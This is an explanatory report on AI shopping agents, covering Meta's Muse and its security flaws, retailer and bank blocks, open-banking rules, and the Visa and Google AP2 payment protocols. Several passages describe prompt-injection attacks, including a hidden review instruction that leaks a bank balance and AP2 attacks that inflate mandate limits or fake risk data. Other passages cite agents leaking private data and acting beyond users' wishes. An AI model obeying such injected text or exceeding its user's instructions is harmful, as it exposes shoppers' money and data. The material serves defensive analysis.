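Five days later, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) described a separate flaw in those protections that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find weaknesses. Meta initially gave it the third-highest rating on its severity scale, according to Reuters, which credited the story to The Information.

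News emerged in October that Meta had fixed a flaw just before the launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta.

The latest report, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026), describes a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. It is the most worrying report for shopping because an agent looking for headphones opens many pages written by strangers. Wardle's attack was much harder to carry out because it needed malicious software on the victim's Mac.

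The four flaws reported in Muse in eleven weeks are poor evidence that it is less secure than its rivals, because a popular new product from Meta attracts more researchers than a small company's agent does.

### Why Amazon shut Muse out

Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether. Meta refused, and Amazon then blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) also reports Meta's refusal.

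Customers who try to use Muse on Amazon now get an automatic message about access by an "unauthorised" agent (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). They can still shop there themselves. Muse runs on Meta's servers, so Amazon can probably recognise its visits more easily than those from a browser on the shopper's own laptop.

Amazon has security reasons for caution. A customer's account contains addresses, past orders and saved cards, and an agent that logs in can see much of this. If the agent's operator suffers a breach, customers may well blame Amazon. A shop also has to tell a customer's agent from a thief's, and it may lose the money if it guesses wrong.

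But Amazon's policy extends well beyond Muse, so a flaw specific to Muse can't explain all of it. Amazon plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported new rules on Amazon's site against two OpenAI programs, one that fetches live web pages for ChatGPT users and one that gathers pages for OpenAI's search engine.

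Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake, because it sells ads next to its search results and an agent that goes straight to a product doesn't look at them. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the tens of billions of dollars Amazon could lose in advertising might be the real reason for its objections. Amazon evidently doesn't object in principle to software that buys things for people, since it is promoting its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which places orders at other companies' shops.

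Amazon bars agents from imitating people or evading tests designed to stop bots, and it can restrict any agent at its "sole discretion", according to EMARKETER's *Amazon implements guardrails as AI agents threaten traffic, ad revenues*. Amazon could therefore continue to block Muse even if Meta fixed every flaw. The rules would be more convincing as a security policy if they set out what an agent had to do to gain access.

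eBay also banned outside "buy-for-me" agents from 20 February 2026, along with bots that order without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. The wording seems to cover Muse, even though Muse asks its user before buying. eBay is also developing its own agent.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon had already taken a similar dispute to court. It asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site in about November 2024, and Perplexity agreed. The agents returned when Perplexity released its Comet browser, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

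According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleges that Comet's agent logged in to customers' accounts, compared products and placed orders, with requests that looked like ordinary browsing. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity broke Amazon's terms of service, carried on after several demands to stop, and put customers at risk by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers. Amazon argues that this amounts to computer fraud, and the case involves a California law on unauthorised access to computer data.

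Perplexity answered publicly before Amazon sued. It wrote that "easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers" and accused Amazon of caring more about showing people ads and confusing offers. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, compared Amazon to a shop that only lets customers hire personal shoppers who work for the shop. Both remarks appear in TechYes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*, which repeats a story from The Verge.

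The comparison to a human personal shopper is good up to a point, but a personal shopper doesn't usually send the customer's account credentials to an employer's computers, and a shop can ask one to leave.

On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to buy from Amazon. The order was temporary, to apply while the two companies argued over whether such tools are legal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). It covered the parts of Amazon's site that require a password, as Ryan explains in *Should Amazon Be Banning AI Shopping Agents From its Platform?* It did not cover product pages that anyone can open.

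The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which had ruled by August. Ballard Spahr calls that decision an early and influential guidepost for retailers considering how to respond to agents. The March order is no longer a safe guide to what shops can do about an unwelcome agent, because that now depends on the appeal ruling. A ruling on a temporary order does not normally end a lawsuit, and the wider question of whether the shop or its customer has the right to authorise an agent is likely to return in other cases.

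Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping and of refusing to stop when asked. Disclosure would have addressed only the first complaint. An operator that conceals its agent risks a lawsuit, but if it discloses the agent, the agent will probably be blocked. Operators therefore have little to gain from disclosure unless some shops give identified agents access.

### Three announcements in three days

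Amazon's block came on 20 September, Wardle's disclosure on 21 September and the banks' paper on 22 September. iXBT.com noted that the paper's release coincided with the other two events, and a reader could easily take the paper for a response to them.

The dates make that unlikely. Six banks in five countries would have struggled to agree on a joint paper in two days, or even in the two weeks since Muse's launch. NatWest had been surveying consumers about agents since 2025. Amazon's objections were nearly two years old, and it announced its block the day before Wardle went public.

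The exact timing looks like coincidence. The banks could have timed the release to catch the news, or added a sentence at the last minute, but nothing in the reporting suggests they did either. The three events do share a cause, which is that agents that could buy from almost any shop had just become available to millions of people.

### When disclosure costs the shopper a choice

The banks want both disclosure and consumer choice, but Amazon's block shows how disclosure can undermine that choice, because a shop can block only the agents it recognises.

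Disclosure can mean several things, and each gives the shop different powers.

| What the shop learns | What it can do with the information |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the order | Guess from behaviour, and sometimes turn away a person by mistake |
| An AI agent placed the order | Check agents' orders more closely, or refuse them all |
| The agent is Muse | Refuse Muse and admit a business partner's agent |
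| The agent is Muse, and this customer approved the purchase | Keep proof for a dispute and screen out thieves, or still refuse Muse |

The information that best protects an honest shop also lets it discriminate most precisely. Visa has built a directory and a protocol to help merchants tell verified agents from other bots, and Mastercard lets only registered agents pay through its scheme, according to Birch. These systems can show that an agent is genuine, but the shop still decides whether to serve it.

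Amazon's block can cost shoppers money. If Amazon sells the headphones for $174 and another shop charges $189, a Muse user who relies on the agent may never learn of the cheaper pair. Using Amazon's own agent means trusting a company that also sells the goods and the ads. Some people also need an agent, such as a blind shopper who finds a shop's website hard to use, and telling them to visit the site themselves does little to help.

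A shop can reply that it has never had to accept every tool its customers bring. That argument is strong for a small retailer, which may have no staff to vet agents and whose customers have plenty of alternatives. It is weaker for Amazon, because Amazon's refusal removes a large part of the market from the agent's search.

Agents could instead identify themselves to the issuer but not to the shop. The banks would get the data they want and shoppers could use any agent, but the shop would lack information about orders whose chargebacks it may have to pay for. Shops could reasonably call that unfair, especially since the proposal came from banks.

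Another approach would require large shops to publish their security conditions and admit any agent that met them. Amazon could then insist on one-time cards, proof of the customer's approval and prompt fixes for flaws, but it could not exclude Muse just to protect its advertising. Someone would have to judge whether the conditions were reasonable, because a shop could write them so that only its partners qualified. Banks might not welcome the precedent, since some block outside agents from customers' accounts.

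The distinction the court made in March suggests a more modest compromise, in which Muse could read Amazon's public pages but not log in. Shops have the strongest case for refusing agents access to customers' private accounts, and the weakest for stopping them from reading prices anyone can see. Muse could then tell the shopper about the $174 pair and leave them to buy it. Amazon would keep control of its accounts and still make the sale, though the shopper might arrive having already decided what to buy and ignore the ads.

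## AI agents inside customers' bank accounts

In October 2026 the largest American banks had to decide, as Amazon had in September, whether to let customers' agents log in, and most refused. On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that major US banks had detected AI agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts. Some seemed to be attempting things their users hadn't asked for. Bank executives called the situation horrifying, but most sources were unnamed, and Mills doesn't say how many accounts or agents were involved and reports no losses.

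Several banks had already limited outside AI agents' access. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes similar limits at those two banks, and *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds the broker Charles Schwab.

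| Bank | What it did | What it said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Turns away agents that use a customer's login | It supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers | Hong |
| Citi | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions | Customers can still give some providers read-only access | Albu |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposit accounts | A person should approve money leaving an account | Albu |
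| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking agents, according to unnamed sources | It has not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms | Mills |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks Muse dozens of times a week | Outside agents cannot move customers' money | PYMNTS |
| Wells Fargo | Is trying to contain the risks, with no specific block reported | No statement reported | Mills |

Schwab's figure is the only one that indicates scale. It is small compared with the roughly 2.5 million people who used Muse each day, but it counts only the attempts that Schwab recognised.

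Bank of America signed the banks' September paper asking AI companies to respect consumer choice, but its own customers now have less choice of agent. The two positions are compatible because the paper was about shopping and the new limits are about deposits. Customers may not see the difference, though, if their agent can't check their balance before making a purchase.

### Shared passwords and break-ins

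Mills writes that agents inside customers' bank accounts generally use the customer's own login with the customer's permission, and told CBS News the same thing in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. This breaks most banks' rules, which require a person to log in. Much of the coverage calls the access "unauthorised", meaning that the bank had not agreed to it, but it isn't theft.

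Mills describes no confirmed break-in, in which an agent enters an account whose owner never gave it access. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue" and got in by itself. That uncertainty is worrying, but it is not evidence that a break-in has happened.

The reports of agents acting on their own are harder to judge. Some banks had tracked agents that phoned call centres, or that appeared to do things independently of what the user wanted. Suppose a customer tells an agent to get a $35 overdraft fee refunded, and the agent phones the bank. The call centre staff hear a machine asking about someone's account and have no way of knowing about the instruction. The customer may have wanted the agent to call, or may have expected it to send an email.

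Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on criminals who allegedly used three open-source AI agents together to break into the systems of at least 27 organisations. Two of the victims lost more than 600,000 card records between them. The attackers controlled those agents, so blocking Muse at the login page would not have stopped them.

### What an agent can learn about its user

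An agent buying headphones needs a delivery address and a way to pay. With a bank login it can learn far more, because a year of transactions can reveal a customer's salary, rent, clinic visits and donations to a political party.

| Item | Where it can go | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The agent's operator, or a fake bank page | Until the customer changes it |
| One-time code | The operator, if the agent can read texts or email | The code expires within minutes, but the message may stay in the agent's records |
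| Balances | The operator, and any data company in between | The figure soon goes out of date, but a stored copy can remain |
| Purchase history | The operator, and shops the agent tells about it | As long as somebody keeps a copy |
| Delivery address | The operator, the shop and the courier | As long as the shop keeps its order records |
| Preferences, such as sizes or a usual budget | The agent's memory, and shops it tells | Often until the user deletes them |

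A password is the most dangerous item in the table, but its owner can change it in a minute. Sharing a purchase history is harder to undo because the history can't be replaced, and asking one company to delete it does not remove copies held by others.

Muse can access much of this without a bank password because it connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps. According to Plaid's announcement, quoted by Hong, users can share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information with Muse. Meta's promise about advertising limits one use of the data but does not commit the company to deleting any of it.

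When OpenAI launched its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, it said it could keep chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them. The limit for ordinary ChatGPT conversations was 30 days. Operator took screenshots to see the page it was working on, so a single visit to a bank's site could leave an image of the customer's balance. It took no screenshots while the user had control of the browser to type a password. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, and its current agents may have different terms.

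### Agents that share more than they need to

An honest agent can still give away private information if it misjudges what a person or shop should know. Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AgentDAM* with 246 tasks on mock shopping, discussion and code-sharing sites. Each task came with a text, such as an email thread, that mixed details the agent needed with private ones it didn't. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models were all prone to using private details they didn't need.

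Shouju Wang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured a related problem in *Privacy in Action*. Their agents read a user's messages or notes and then wrote to someone else, and an AI model judged whether the result revealed something it shouldn't. GPT-4o leaked private information in 33% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 36%. When the researchers added a step in which the model listed each piece of information it might share and considered whether the recipient ought to have it, leaks fell to 8% and 7%, with little loss of usefulness.

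Those models are old, and the Microsoft test concerned messages, not purchases. The results still show much of the leaking was avoidable, since the same models leaked far less when something made them stop and check. But an 8% leak rate is high for an agent that writes to shops every day.

In the headphones example, the agent might leak private information in a delivery note asking the courier to try next door because the customer is in hospital until Friday. It might also type "headphones for hearing loss" into a shop's search box when the customer asked only for a clear sound. A link to a bank account makes such leaks more serious. Alavi and Nozari's simulated sellers had to estimate from the conversation what a shopper would pay, but an agent that has read the customer's bank balance might reveal it to the seller.

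### A password compared with a limited key

Suppose a customer wants the agent to check that there is $189 in the account before it orders. If the customer shares their password, the agent logs in as them, perhaps after fetching a one-time code from their texts, and the bank sees a correct login. The agent needs only the balance, but it can now see every account and may be able to send money or change the postal address. Changing the password is the only sure way to shut the agent out later, and having shared it can complicate a claim for a refund.

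American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* describes screen scraping, an older practice in which data companies log in with customers' credentials and copy what they find. In November 2025, Wells Fargo and PNC Bank told one of these companies, Trustly, to stop. An AI agent works in a similar way, but it can also decide what to click next.

With permissioned access, the agent's operator sends the customer to the bank's own page, where the customer logs in and chooses what to share, for example the current account but not the savings account. The bank then issues a digital key to the operator or to a company such as Plaid. The key only allows the company to read the current account's balance, and it identifies which company is making the request. A thief who stole the key could see the balance but couldn't spend the money. The customer can cancel the key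 in the bank's app without changing their password, but this doesn't delete data the operator has already copied.

Most banks already allow read-only access of this kind or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and budgeting apps such as Quicken have long used it. A JPMorgan spokesperson said customers should never share a password with any person or thing (김, 2026, *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'*). JPMorgan has made deals with Plaid, so a Chase customer can probably still see a balance in Muse even though the bank blocks Muse at the login page. Meta declined to tell Hong whether more blocks would affect Muse's financial features.

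Read-only access is safer, but it still carries a risk when the agent also shops. JPMorganChase's *Securing Agentic AI* argues for lighter safeguards on confined agents that can only read, and much stronger ones on agents that combine untrusted material, sensitive data and the power to act externally. A shopping agent linked to a bank account is in the second group, even if the bank has given it no power to pay. It reads pages written by strangers and fills in forms on them, so someone could hide an instruction in a headphone review telling it to enter the customer's balance in a form. The bank would see only a normal request for data, so the agent's operator would have to block access to the banking information while the agent browses.

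### The fight over Section 1033

American law gives bank customers a right to their data, but the government has not settled how the right works. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires financial institutions to give consumers certain information about their accounts on request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, this duty is subject to rules from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

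The CFPB finished those rules only in October 2024. They would have made banks give any company the customer authorised free access to balances, transactions, upcoming bills and the information needed to start a payment, as Digital Transactions reported at the time. Those companies would have had to accept limits on how they managed the data. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued within hours.

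Under President Trump the CFPB first planned to drop the rule. Then, in July 2025, JPMorgan told data companies that it would start charging them for access. American Banker's *What's next in the fight over the CFPB's open banking rule?* reports that the agency responded by asking the court to pause the lawsuit and announcing that it would rewrite the rule. A federal court has since barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 version during the rewrite, so the first deadline for banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

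The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review on 6 August 2026. Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, in this case until early November, but can run longer. Bloom Credit (2026), a company that sells credit data services, still listed the proposal as under review in October. A public comment period and then a final rule would follow the review, so American banks are unlikely to face binding federal duties on data sharing soon.

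Much of the argument is about fees. JPMorgan says, correctly, that maintaining and protecting the systems that share data costs money. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Fight for Open Banking* replies that a fee turns a right into a tax and makes it harder for customers to leave. A November 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee points out that few people could use years of bank records without a company's help, so charging the company amounts to charging the customer.

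The CFPB has considered a compromise that would let banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. This would affect agents more than older apps. A budgeting app that checks a balance once a day makes about 30 requests a month, while an agent that checks before every possible purchase could make 300.

The other dispute, over who may act as a consumer's representative, directly affects AI companies. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) lists this among the questions the agency reopened. Banks wanted to allow access only to companies with a fiduciary duty to the customer. A company such as Meta would have struggled to meet that test while taking a fee from shops. People in the industry told Bloomberg Government that the new proposal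 probably won't go as far as the banks wanted (*CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*).

Some states may act first. Two bills in the New York legislature would require financial institutions to build a data-sharing interface, and would ban fees for using it and limit the grounds for refusing a request. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) suggests the bills could become a model for other states, but both were still in committee in June.

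None of these rules would clearly require JPMorgan to let Muse move money. Section 1033 covers information, and even the 2024 rule would have given an agent the details needed for a payment but not the right to log in and send it.

### How Britain handles access

Britain settled most of these questions years ago. Since 2018 its largest banks, including NatWest, have had to give outside companies access to their customers' accounts through a standard interface if the customer agrees. The companies need permission from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and banks can't charge them for this basic access. FDATA, a trade body for financial technology companies that would have to pay any American fee, says no open banking system anywhere lets banks charge for data that customers have agreed to share.

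The British system also covers payments. An approved company can set up a bank transfer, and the customer usually confirms it in the bank's own app. A bank may refuse a company access if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use, but it has to tell the regulator. The bank can't refuse an approved company just because that company might persuade customers to move their savings.

A British agent could therefore check the balance and prepare the $189 payment without ever seeing a password. Its operator would need the regulator's permission or an approved partner, which shuts out anyone who builds an agent at home. The payment would be a bank transfer, so the customer would have no chargeback right. Approving a company also doesn't guarantee that its agent will make good decisions, because the rules were written when the software connecting to bank accounts mostly did what its programmers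 had specified.

### What the banks stand to lose

Many customers leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing because moving it is a nuisance. An agent could move it for them overnight. The average American current account pays 0.1% interest, or $10 a year on $10,000. Accounts paying between 3.3% and 5% would earn $330 to $500 on the same balance.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has estimated what this could cost the banks, according to 张 in *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profit. The estimate assumes that the banks would have to pay interest on all of it. Customers have little to gain from moving money they need for next week's bills, so the real cost would probably be lower.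 It would still be large enough to influence any bank's view of outside agents.

Slok's argument also matters to the public, because banks use these cheap deposits to make loans. If millions of agents ran on a few models and moved money on the same day, a healthy bank might struggle to pay everyone. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu. But the danger would be just as great if the agents belonged to banks. Limiting how fast any automated service can move money would address this danger more directly than letting each bank decide which competitors to exclude.

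Even a bank with no deposits to protect would have good reason to reject shared passwords. An agent with a full login can empty an account, the bank often can't tell whose instructions the agent is following, and Muse had four reported flaws in its first eleven weeks. Customers lose little when a bank rejects shared passwords, provided they have another way to connect the agent.

The banks' motives matter more for payments. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to sweep customers' spare money, according to PYMNTS. The bank evidently thinks its own software can do this safely. Dimon said JPMorgan would keep outside agents out until it had built tools to protect customers. If it builds those tools and still blocks outside agents, the security explanation will be much less convincing.

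### An arrangement that would answer both sides

A fair arrangement would ban shared passwords and require banks to offer a limited key instead. Any operator that met published security conditions, such as proving its identity, fixing flaws promptly and keeping bank data away from pages its agent reads, could apply for one. An outside body would rule on disputed refusals, because a bank should not decide alone on a company that wants its customers' savings.

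The customer would choose what the key could do. Reading one balance would need a single approval. To send money, the agent would prepare the transfer and the customer would approve the amount and the recipient in the bank's app. This matches Bank of America's demand that a person approve money leaving an account, and a customer could still move $10,000 to a bank that pays 4%. The same conditions would apply to Smart Cash, so if JPMorgan let its own tool move money without asking each time, an outside agent that met the same standard could do the same.

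In August 2026 Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Users had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money, Hong writes. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy with the customer-service company Sierra that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Banks would have to trust that proof, and they may want a standard that Meta does not control.

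Customers who want an agent to pay without asking are safer giving it a separate account than wider access to their main one. According to American Banker, the broker Robinhood already offers accounts for agents with their own funds, spending limits and a switch that cuts the agent off, though the customer carries the risk. A shopper could put $250 in such an account for the headphones. The agent could lose that $250, but it couldn't reach the salary, rent money or savings in the main account.

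Fees could still undermine an arrangement like this. A bank that had to admit a rival's agent could charge so much for each request that nobody used it. A cap based on the cost of providing the data would let banks recover their expenses. Customers would also need to see any charge before they connected an agent, since a $5 monthly fee takes $60 a year out of the extra interest the agent earns them.

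## Payment records that show what the shopper authorised

A limited key controls what an agent can reach in a bank account but doesn't prove what the shopper asked the agent to buy. The audit record the banks want would need that proof. Visa, Mastercard and Google have been building parts of it since 2025, mostly with digital signatures.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature uses two matching keys, each a very long number. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign an order, software reduces it to a short string called a hash. If somebody changes $119 to $719 in the order, the hash will be completely different. The software combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the order.

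A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact text. The text can still be wrong, and the signer may never have read it. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

### How Visa's protocol identifies an agent

Websites have usually recognised agents by the name their software reports and by their internet address. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out that software can fake both. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol relies on a signature instead.

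Visa first vets the agent and lists it in a registry. The agent then signs every request it sends to a shop's website. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop rebuilds the signed text from details of the request, then checks the signature with the agent's public key. Each signature has a time limit and works only once, so a criminal can't copy a genuine request and send it again.

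According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the request can carry three kinds of information: that Visa has approved the agent and whether it is browsing or buying, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and payment details. A shoe shop would therefore know that an approved agent was there to buy something, but not that its user takes a size 9 or has set a limit of $120.

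According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, an unofficial guide, the agent signs the customer and payment data with the same key it uses for the web request. If so, those signatures prove only what the agent sent, and the shop needs other evidence that the shopper agreed to it.

The protocol is practical because it works with ordinary web requests. An agent can sign them while it uses a shop's own pages, which is how most agents on Forter's network were buying by late November. The protocol offers little protection against prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction still has its genuine key.

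### A card token for one agent

The agent-bound token is a substitute card number that only one agent can use, so it identifies the agent in the payment. Lobo describes Visa's passkey, which lets the shopper approve a payment with a fingerprint or face scan.

The network would enforce a $120 limit on the token even if a criminal had taken over the agent. It would still let through a $119 payment for hiking boots, because a card payment doesn't normally list the goods.

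### Turning a request into a mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, comes closest to the record the banks want. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 companies supported AP2's launch in September 2025. The first version had intent, cart and payment mandates, and many descriptions of AP2 still use those names.

The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). It has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular order. Open mandates let an agent buy while the shopper is away.

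Suppose a shopper asks an agent for size 9 running shoes, under $120, by Friday, and then goes to work. The agent has to translate this request into fields that other computers can check.

| The shopper's words | What the mandates can contain |
|---|---|
| "running shoes" | A list of acceptable product codes |
| "size 9" | Part of each product code |
| "under $120" | A maximum payment of 11,999 cents |
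| "by Friday" | No standard field for a delivery date |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines goods by their codes, not by a description. The agent therefore has to search and decide which shoes would be acceptable before the shopper signs anything.

The price is easier to express, although the documentation is inconsistent about how to write it. The definition requires a whole number of cents, but one of the examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Under the definition, a developer who entered 120 for this shopper would have set a limit of $1.20, too low for the agent to buy any shoes.

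AP2 has a field for the payment date, and the mandate can expire on Friday. Either would stop the agent from paying too late, but the shoes could still arrive the following week. Developers may add new kinds of limits, such as a delivery date. But any shop that doesn't recognise the new limit must treat it as unmet, and the shopper may then have to approve the order personally.

### Who signs what, and when

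The agent drafts the open mandates and passes them to what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen that must be run by conventional software, not an AI model. The shopper reads the limits there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint.

AP2 allows two kinds of signature. The shopper can sign with a digital credential from an outside body, such as a bank. Otherwise, the AI company collects the shopper's approval on its own screen and signs on their behalf. The second method is easier to set up, but it means the company vouches for the shopper's consent to purchases made by its own agent. The company can't change the mandate later without being noticed, because the shop and the payment companies receive signed copies of the parts they need.

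On Tuesday the agent finds an acceptable pair for $112. The purchase produces these records:

| Record | Who signs it | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The shopper, or the AI company for them | Monday | Acceptable product codes, one pair, allowed shops, expiry time |
| Open Payment Mandate | The shopper, or the AI company for them | Monday | Maximum of $119.99, allowed shops, expiry time |
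| Checkout | The shop | Tuesday, once the basket is ready | Product code, price of $112, delivery and returns terms |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | Tuesday, before payment | The shop's checkout and its hash |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | Tuesday, before payment | The shop, $112, the card and the same hash |
| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | Tuesday, after each accepts or rejects the order | The result, with an order or payment number |

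Both open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a different program can't use them. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which may be the shopper's digital wallet. The provider checks them against the limits and releases a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which checks that the product code is on the list and that the basket hasn't changed.

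The shared hash ties the payment to this pair of shoes. A thief who copied the Payment Mandate couldn't use it for a television, even one that cost $112. *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how the mandates fit into the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for shops' checkouts, requires the signed mandate to include the shop's signature on the terms. If the shop later claimed that the price had been $118, the record would show that it had signed for $112.

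### What the card's issuer can check

An issuer that receives both Payment Mandates can check that the signatures are genuine, that the mandate had not expired, that $112 is within the limit, and that the shopper allowed this shop and card. But it can't see that the shopper is buying shoes, because the Payment Mandates contain only a hash of the basket.

The issuer may not receive even that much. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, and the card network where one takes part, to check the Payment Mandate, but it doesn't require the issuer to do so. If the shopper complains, the issuer needs to get the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent's operator. The specification calls an automatic way to fetch it very useful but doesn't provide one. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records.

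EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is also working on this gap for card payments. It has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies in a card payment see what the customer had authorised, information they don't routinely share today. Of the current projects, this one most directly addresses what issuers lack.

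### The wrong shoes for $119

Suppose the shopper runs on roads and the agent buys a size 9 trail-running shoe for $119. If the shopper had approved only a road model, the shop would have had to reject the order because the product code wouldn't have matched. But the agent had put the trail shoe on its list on Monday. The shopper saw two unfamiliar names on a phone screen, assumed both were suitable, and approved them.

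A shopper can end up with the wrong shoes even when every signature is valid, the price is under the limit, and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. The mandate proves that the shopper gave permission to buy the shoes, but not that the agent chose well.

AP2's own sample mandate shows how easily this could happen with sizes. It covers a women's size 9 sneaker, but the title in the open mandate is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only in the product code. If a screen displayed only the title, the shopper would have to approve the shoes without seeing their size.

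According to the documentation, an agent may choose badly, but the limits still cap the damage. That helps, since this shopper can't lose more than $119.99 on the order. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* also lists misunderstood requests among the failures that involve no criminal. A cap limits the loss from each such mistake, but it doesn't stop an agent from regularly buying the wrong $119 shoes.

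Monday's message would help explain the mistake, but AP2 has no standard field for the shopper's own words. If the shopper had asked for "road running shoes", the agent's error would be obvious. But the shopper asked only for "running shoes", which include trail shoes, so even a perfect record could not show that the agent broke an instruction. A good shop assistant, though, would probably have asked where the customer runs.

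The shopper would have had a better chance of catching the mistake if they had stayed to approve the final order. AP2 also supports this, and the shopper then signs for one pair at one price. But they would have to be available when the agent found the pair, and they would still need to notice the word "trail".

### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treat every agent as a possible attacker. The protocol therefore requires conventional software to check the limits, so a hijacked agent can't raise them after the shopper has signed. The agent can still influence what the shopper signs.

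Aviv and colleagues, who work at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, looked for ways to exploit this. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high-risk in at least one of the technical set-ups they considered. They then built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. The seller claimed in its terms that the checkout might need a limit of up to $80. A faulty update had weakened the agent's check on the user's limits, so the agent accepted this explanation and drafted a mandate with the higher limit. The user trusted the agent and approved the mandate, and the seller charged $80 without any forgery.

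The same trick could raise the $120 limit on the running shoes to $150. To prevent this, Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and reject any figure above the user's original limit. That check only works if the screen's software gets the original limit from somewhere other than the agent's draft.

Another attack involved the risk information sent with a payment. AP2's documentation says the Trusted Surface collects this data, but in Google's sample code the agent could fill it in, and nothing checked where it came from. A fraudster with a stolen card could therefore run an agent that falsely reported that the cardholder had passed an extra identity check. An issuer that relied on this report would be worse off than if it had received no report.

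Two earlier studies tested version 0.1. Aviv and colleagues report that one used malicious content to manipulate an agent's product rankings and leak user data, despite the signed mandates. The other found ways to reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse, but one of the new demonstrations got around them by tricking the agent into reverting to the older version.

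Each severity rating starts with the average of two scores out of ten, one for conventional severity and one for features of AI agents such as autonomy. That average is multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks had worked in tests but not in real use. Manipulating what the agent reads before the shopper signs scored 8.3 and 6.5, giving a rating of 7.2, just inside the high-risk band, which starts at 7.0. Eight other experts rated a sample of the threats, and their answers produced the same risk band in 111 of 120 cases.

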